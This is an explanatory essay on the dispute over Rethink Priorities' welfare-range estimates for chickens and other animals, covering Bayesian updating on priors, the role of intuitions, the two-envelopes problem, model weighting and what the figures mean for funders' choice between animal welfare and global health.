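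Sempere's main conclusion was that people can ignore the estimates if they have a strong prior or think it likely enough that the research went wrong. The bottom row of the table suggests that a strong prior isn't enough without some chance of error in the research. When that chance is zero, Sempere has to accept the reported estimate of 0.332 despite his strong prior. He has to give up the 40% probability he had put on a welfare range of zero, and his average rises to 27 times what it was.

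The shape of the prior matters even more. Sempere suggested that a less confident person could mix the lognormal with a uniform distribution, which gives equal probability to every value from 0 to 1. Suppose this person keeps nine tenths of Sempere's prior, including its share at zero, and spreads the other tenth evenly over that range. With a 50% chance of error, the estimate raises her average from about 0.05 to about 0.095. Her final figure is almost fifty times Sempere's, but most of the difference comes from her prior, since a tenth of the probability with an average of 0.5 contributes 0.05. If she also puts the chance of error at 10%, she ends up at about 0.27, not far below the published figure.

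Sempere could also have chosen a factor other than ten. If sound research could miss by a factor of a hundred, true values down to 0.0033 could produce a report of 0.332 without any error. With his original prior and a 50% chance of error, the average would then be about 0.0027, and the chance that the research went wrong would fall from 99.5% to about 80%, a level at which a reader might take the research seriously. He was therefore right that the details of this function don't matter much for the average, though they matter a good deal for the chance that the research went wrong.

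### Using the whole interval

Sempere suggested fitting a distribution to Rethink Priorities' 90% interval and updating on that instead of on a single number. The inverse-variance formula from Karnofsky's post gives a rough idea of the effect. The formula has to be applied to logarithms here, and zero has no logarithm, so it covers only the 60% of the prior that is on nonzero values.

On a natural log scale, the nonzero part of the prior has a standard deviation of about 1.19. The published interval for chickens runs from 0.002 to 0.869, and a lognormal distribution of that width has a standard deviation of about 1.85 on the same scale. If that distribution is centred on 0.332, the estimate gets 29% of the weight and the prior 71%, which raises the median about fivefold, from about 0.0014 to 0.007. Sempere's own calculation, by contrast, leaves the median of the nonzero part almost unchanged.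 The weighting formula makes no allowance for failed research, so an estimate far from the prior always pulls the result toward itself.

This contrast is only rough, because the published distribution isn't lognormal. On a logarithmic scale, the middle of the interval is 0.042, and 0.332 is much nearer the top than the bottom. Centring the fitted curve on 0.042 instead would raise the adjusted median only to 0.0038. Duffy built the trait-based part mostly from normal curves but used a lognormal for one model with heavily skewed results. The neuron-count model adds a separate cluster at 0.0024.

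That cluster lies well inside Sempere's own range of 1/5000 to 1/100, but his calculation doesn't reflect this overlap because it uses only the central figure. Anyone updating on the full distribution would have to decide whether the neuron-count result supports his low values or comes from one more model that might be wrong.

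## Whether a personal prior should count against the estimates

In the post presenting Rethink Priorities' estimates, Fischer wrote that he didn't think readers who don't share the project's assumptions could just ignore the results. They could adjust the estimates but would still need them as a baseline, because a project with different philosophical assumptions would build on the same methods. Sempere's calculation supports ignoring the estimates if a reader has a strong prior and some doubt about the research.

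### Fischer's three objections

On 20 February 2023, the day after Sempere posted his calculation, Fischer told him that people should basically ignore their priors about animals' welfare ranges. He thought such priors were probably not about welfare ranges at all, and were uncalibrated and objectionably biased. Sempere answered the next day.

Sempere agreed that his prior was about how much he cares about chickens' experiences, not about their welfare ranges. Fischer didn't blame him, since effective altruists often use "moral weight" for a mixture of an animal's value, the strength of one's reasons to help it and the strength of one's concern. Sempere was still irritated, because he had admitted the mismatch prominently in his post. Because of that mismatch, one can't use the prior to show that Rethink Priorities' estimate of 0.332 for chickens is too high, or use the estimate, without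 further assumptions, to show that the prior is too low.

The charge about calibration comes from *Don't Balk at Animal-friendly Results*, an earlier post in the same series, in which Fischer explains that forecasters calibrate their intuitions by making predictions and learning from the results. Nobody can do this for the intensity of a chicken's pain, because nobody ever finds out the answer. Sempere replied that he would be surprised if his prior were uncalibrated, since he is fairly familiar with forecasting, and that the charge would be tricky to prove. This is a weak defence of a belief about chickens, because skill at forecasting questions that get answered may not carry over to this one. But Fischer admits that the team also has no independent way to check whether its welfare ranges are accurate. The lack of calibration is therefore a reason to be less confident in both the prior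 and the estimate.

Sempere thought the charge of bias presupposed moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. If he was a relativist, or was only describing his own values, he saw little for Fischer to object to. Fischer had already pointed out that anyone who defends a low value for chickens this way has no answer to a person who uses the same strategy to assign a very low value to other humans. Sempere accepted this as a downside of relativism but added that realists share it, since they can't convince a white supremacist or an egoist that all lives are equal either.

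That reply is about persuasion, whereas Fischer was asking about justification. A realist who fails to persuade a racist can still hold that the racist is mistaken, while a relativist can say so only by the relativist's own standards. But relativists have more grounds for criticizing the racist than Sempere suggested. If the racist cares less about some people because he believes they feel less pain, that belief is false on any theory of morality.

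### Facts and values in one number

Beliefs about chickens can be wrong in the same way, so research can correct a statement of someone's values when that statement rests on a mistaken belief. Suppose Ann and Ben both put the relative value of a chicken's experience at 0.001. Ann thinks a chicken's feelings are a hundredth as intense as a human's, and she gives them a tenth of the weight she would give equally intense human feelings. Ben thinks they are a third as intense and gives them three thousandths of the weight. If both now accept 0.332 as the true ratio of intensities, Ann's figure rises to 0.033, while Ben's stays at about 0.001.

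Sempere didn't say whether his 40% probability of not caring about chickens at all expresses doubt that they feel much or a suspicion that he wouldn't care even if they did. His prior is hard to read as purely a report of taste, because then he would have had no reason to update it on anyone's research. Someone who is unsure what he values must think that something could inform him, and facts about what chickens feel are an obvious candidate.

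St. Jules's proposal would make some of this explicit by putting separate priors on two ratios, one between chicken and human suffering and the other between human suffering and human flourishing. Rethink Priorities' figure for chickens is evidence about only the first. For the second, St. Jules pointed to the argument about hedonism in which Rethink Priorities imagines a man named Tortured Tim.

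Suppose Tim is in extreme physical pain from torture but still has friends, knowledge and other good things in his life. Suppose also that pleasure and pain alone can move a human between −50 and 50. If Tim's pain puts him at −50 and the other goods don't lift him above zero, those goods are worth at most 50 points, and including them widens the human range from 100 points to at most 150. The torture may also have deprived him of half of those goods, which raises the limit to 200. Allowing for bad things besides pain, such as being violated, that matter as much as those goods raises it to 300. Rejecting hedonism would therefore change the comparison with animals by a factor of about three, and the team allowed for a factor of ten to be cautious.

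The argument itself relies on the intuition that no amount of friendship or knowledge makes a day of torture worth living through. Joel Tan, who compares charitable causes for a living, was not convinced that the results hold up without hedonism. If being alive has great value in itself, and most animals can't share in that value, a healthy year of human life could be worth far more than the welfare ranges suggest. Fischer replied that even if non-hedonic goods raised the human range a hundredfold relative to animals, corporate campaigns for chickens would still look very good on many calculations.

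### Are intuitions evidence about what animals feel?

In an exchange about bees with a commenter named LGS, Fischer said he was open to giving intuitions a fair amount of weight in moral reasoning, but didn't think they reveal anything important about how much animals can suffer. Someone can save a human over a beehive without believing that bees feel almost nothing. They may think that many small harms don't always outweigh a large one, or that death is much worse for humans.

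Fischer describes several ways intuitions about intensity can go wrong. People confuse variety with intensity. Humans have kinds of sorrow that chickens lack, but losing a friend needn't hurt more at any one moment than breaking a limb. People also go from being unable to imagine a chicken's pain to thinking it must be different, and from there to thinking it must be weaker. In an experiment by Bratanova and colleagues (2011), participants read about a marsupial from Papua New Guinea. Those who learned that people hunt it for food judged it less capable of suffering than those who didn't.

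Surveys give another reason for distrust. Jason Schukraft reviewed several of them in Rethink Priorities' *How to measure capacity for welfare and moral status* (2020). The blogger Scott Alexander asked 50 people how many animals of various species are worth one human, and the median answer for chickens was 500. When one of his commenters repeated the survey with 263 people, the median was 25. Rethink Priorities then surveyed 490 people. Many valued animals equally with humans, and many others considered a human infinitely more valuable. The economists Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk inferred from a telephone survey of a thousand Americans that the average person equates one human's suffering with that of about 11,500 farm animals.

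The median respondent in Alexander's survey valued a chicken at 0.002 of a human. This happens to match Sempere's adjusted average, although Alexander's respondents compared lives rather than moments. The repeat survey gives 0.04. If these answers are all estimates of one quantity, most of them are far off, and Sempere has no obvious way to show that his is an exception.

Schukraft nevertheless drew a milder conclusion than Fischer. He considered overall judgments an acceptable stopgap for organisations that can't spend thousands of hours on the subject, and doubted that simple quantitative models would outperform experts' overall judgments. He was willing to combine such judgments with a study of traits, as long as the traits got more weight. His position is closer to what Sempere did than to ignoring priors.

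LGS went further and argued that the models consist of intuitions too. LGS's own judgment already takes into account findings such as "bees play", along with many facts that the models leave out. The models mostly weight the traits equally, while LGS gives a few of them far more weight than the rest and argued that equal weights are just as arbitrary. LGS offered to write a program that would take the same list of traits and output a welfare range of 0.00000001.

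In reply, Fischer said that he began the project inclined to see insects as little robots. Reading about them changed what he thought he should say, though it probably didn't shift his intuitions much. He worried more about how to score individual traits and handle missing data than about hidden intuitions, and he pointed out that the team's actual views were its broad judgments, not the specific values. This doesn't answer the point about weights, which research on bees can't settle. The models do offer a list of verdicts that others can check one at a time. LGS's program would too, but its author would have to defend the weights that produced such a tiny number.

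The researchers may also be biased. *Is RP's Moral Weights Project too animal friendly?* notes that they had either advocated for animals in the past or were neutral at best, and that none had publicly doubted that animals have high moral weight. Fischer has acknowledged that he isn't immune to motivated reasoning after more than a decade of work on animal issues, though he has often criticised arguments made on animals' behalf. Working out who is more biased wouldn't settle the dispute, because a biased researcher can still estimate chickens' welfare range correctly.

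### How large a discount?

Rethink Priorities did accept several reasons to lower its figures. The table applies each of them separately to the 0.332 for chickens.

| Reason for a discount | Size that Fischer and Rethink Priorities consider defensible | Result for chickens |
|---|---|---|
| Few studies report that an animal lacks a trait | 25% to 50% | 0.25 to 0.17 |
| Hedonism is false | About two thirds, or 90% to be cautious | 0.11, or 0.03 |
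| Chickens may not be sentient | A probability of sentience no lower than 0.3 | About 0.11 |
| Unitarianism is false | Some factor, with no stated limit | Any lower figure |

Sempere's average of 0.00196 is 99.4% below 0.332, but it is a relative value, so the percentage doesn't measure an error in the welfare range. It also isn't quite the kind of discount that Rethink Priorities ruled out, which corrected only for missing negative findings and didn't include every possible adjustment. Multiplying the first three discounts in the table at their limits gives about 0.0055, nearly three times Sempere's average. Someone who also counted a chicken's welfare at a third of a human's would get close to his number.

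That last step requires giving up unitarianism. When a reader asked about further research, Fischer guessed that the alternative sets no limit on how far one may discount welfare simply because it is an animal's, and he counted this against that view. For someone who accepts that view anyway, no finding about chickens can rule out a relative value as low as Sempere's.

### The two-envelopes problem

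An average relative value also depends on the unit it is measured in. Suppose a donor thinks a chicken is equally likely to count for a tenth of a human or a thousandth. Measured in humans, a chicken is worth 0.0505 on average. Measured in chickens, a human is worth either 10 or 1,000, which averages 505, and this makes a chicken worth about 0.002 of a human. The donor's beliefs are the same, but the first answer is about 25 times the second. The larger number dominates each average, so measuring in chickens instead of humans shifts the weight from the possibility that chickens matter a lot to the possibility that they matter little.

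Philosophers call this the two-envelopes problem, after a puzzle about choosing between two sums of money. Karnofsky raised it in 2018 while considering how to divide grants between humans and animals. He found human units more intuitive but knew of no clear principle for choosing them. St. Jules has since defended human units, arguing that people know the value of welfare from their own experience, so the open question is how far animals have something similar. Even then, the unit isn't entirely fixed, because a person can be unsure how two of their own pains compare.

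Sempere and Rethink Priorities both work in human units, so the choice of unit doesn't explain the gap between their estimates. Sempere could hardly have used chicken units instead, because his 40% probability that a chicken is worth zero would make a human worth infinitely many chickens on average.

### What is at stake for funders

Later in 2023, Ariel Simnegar argued in *Open Phil Should Allocate Most Neartermist Funding to Animal Welfare* that Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, should gradually move most of its spending on present-day problems to animal welfare. Simnegar relied on Rethink Priorities' weights and estimated that animal work had about a thousandfold advantage.

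Emily Oehlsen, who led Open Philanthropy's grants for global health and wellbeing, replied that Open Philanthropy estimated the gap to be within a factor of ten, which was well within the margin of error. Open Philanthropy used lower moral weights than Rethink Priorities did, based partly on earlier work by Luke Muehlhauser. It also thought that the best remaining opportunities for farmed animals were about a fifth as cost-effective as the past average, because grants had already covered many of the strongest campaigns. That accounts for a factor of five out of at least a hundred. The remaining factor of twenty or so must come mostly from moral weights and from assumptions about how bad an animal's life can be compared with how good. Oehlsen declined to give precise weights because she feared people would read too much into them.

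If Simnegar's thousandfold advantage is proportional to the moral weight, replacing 0.332 with Sempere's average of 0.00196 reduces that advantage to about sixfold. Applying Oehlsen's factor of five as well makes animal and human work about equal. Sempere told readers not to use his number this way, but the arithmetic shows roughly how low a weight must be to change the ranking.

Some critics of the weights would fund more animal work regardless. Simnegar's follow-up, *Why I Still Think AW >> GH At The Margin*, which compares animal welfare with global health, quotes Shulman as unmoved by the Moral Weight Project but in favour of more animal grants because the field is so neglected. Another critic preferred neuron counts and still found animal charities ahead by a factor of ten. Open Philanthropy was not committed to moving money even if the gap turned out to be large. It set a separate minimum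 standard for grants in each area and was unsure whether to try to equalise the good done by the last dollar across them.

### The criticism and reply of 2026

James Brobin resumed the dispute in June 2026 with *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project*, which argues that many effective altruists trust the estimates too much. By then the team had moved to the three models in Fischer's book. Brobin objected that the additive model, which has the most weight, treats traits as either present or absent, so shrimp and bonobos both count as social. The model uses 48 traits, and a list of 5,000 narrower ones would probably favour cognitively sophisticated animals. Assuming that traits multiply each other's effects, instead of adding to them, would also produce very different numbers.

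Fischer acknowledged all of these limitations in a comment the next day. He noted that better evidence on neglected species would raise the figures for fish and flies, while finer grading of traits would lower some others. He described the models as toy models that no one should trust on their own. He wrote that they make sense only alongside both more general reasons to expect small differences between species under hedonism and a policy of not assuming differences that nobody can justify. He thought people should give their priors little weight and have low confidence in the alternatives as well.

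The general reasons he had in mind resemble those in *Don't Balk at Animal-friendly Results*. Fischer argued there that if greater intelligence had made more intense feelings useful, the worst human pains should be tied to the things intelligence helps with, such as long-term planning. But the worst pains of both humans and other animals come from injury, hunger and thirst. Intelligence may only allow finer distinctions within the same range. Animals that can't reason about avoiding future harm might even need stronger pain to learn to avoid it.

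These are reasons to expect a certain answer before looking at any particular species' traits, so they amount to a prior. Fischer starts from small differences and asks for evidence of large ones, which has the same effect as a prior concentrated near equality. If the models are weak evidence on their own, most of the disagreement between Fischer and someone who thinks chickens feel very little comes from their starting points. Fischer has given arguments for his that others can examine, while Sempere gave only his numbers. But readers have to judge what is plausible about animal minds to weigh those arguments, and Fischer can't exclude that judgment just by calling it a prior.

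The weights on the models raise the same difficulty. Vasco Grilo has objected that they are close to arbitrary and the book justifies them in about one line. People who don't know how to weight three models rarely give any of them less than a few percent, even when one should get almost no weight. Grilo imagines asking seven-year-olds how gravity weakens with distance. If 60% chose the correct exponent of −2, 20% chose −20 and 20% chose −200, the average would be an absurd −45.2.

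For chickens, the 10% weight on the equality model matters less than this suggests. Removing that model and scaling up the weights on the other two would lower the book's average only from 0.40 to about a third. Fischer has similarly argued that putting 20% credence on a welfare range of zero would cut the estimates by far less than a factor of ten. Lowering 0.40 to 0.002 this way would require 99.5% credence in zero.

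The choice of models can make far more difference. In a comment on Brobin's post, Grilo proposed estimating an animal's welfare range by raising its neuron count, as a fraction of the human count, to some power, and considered exponents from 0 to 2 reasonable. An exponent of 0.188 fits the book's results fairly well and gives chickens a welfare range of about 0.32. An exponent of 0 gives them 1, an exponent of 1 gives 0.0024, and an exponent of 2 gives about 0.000006.
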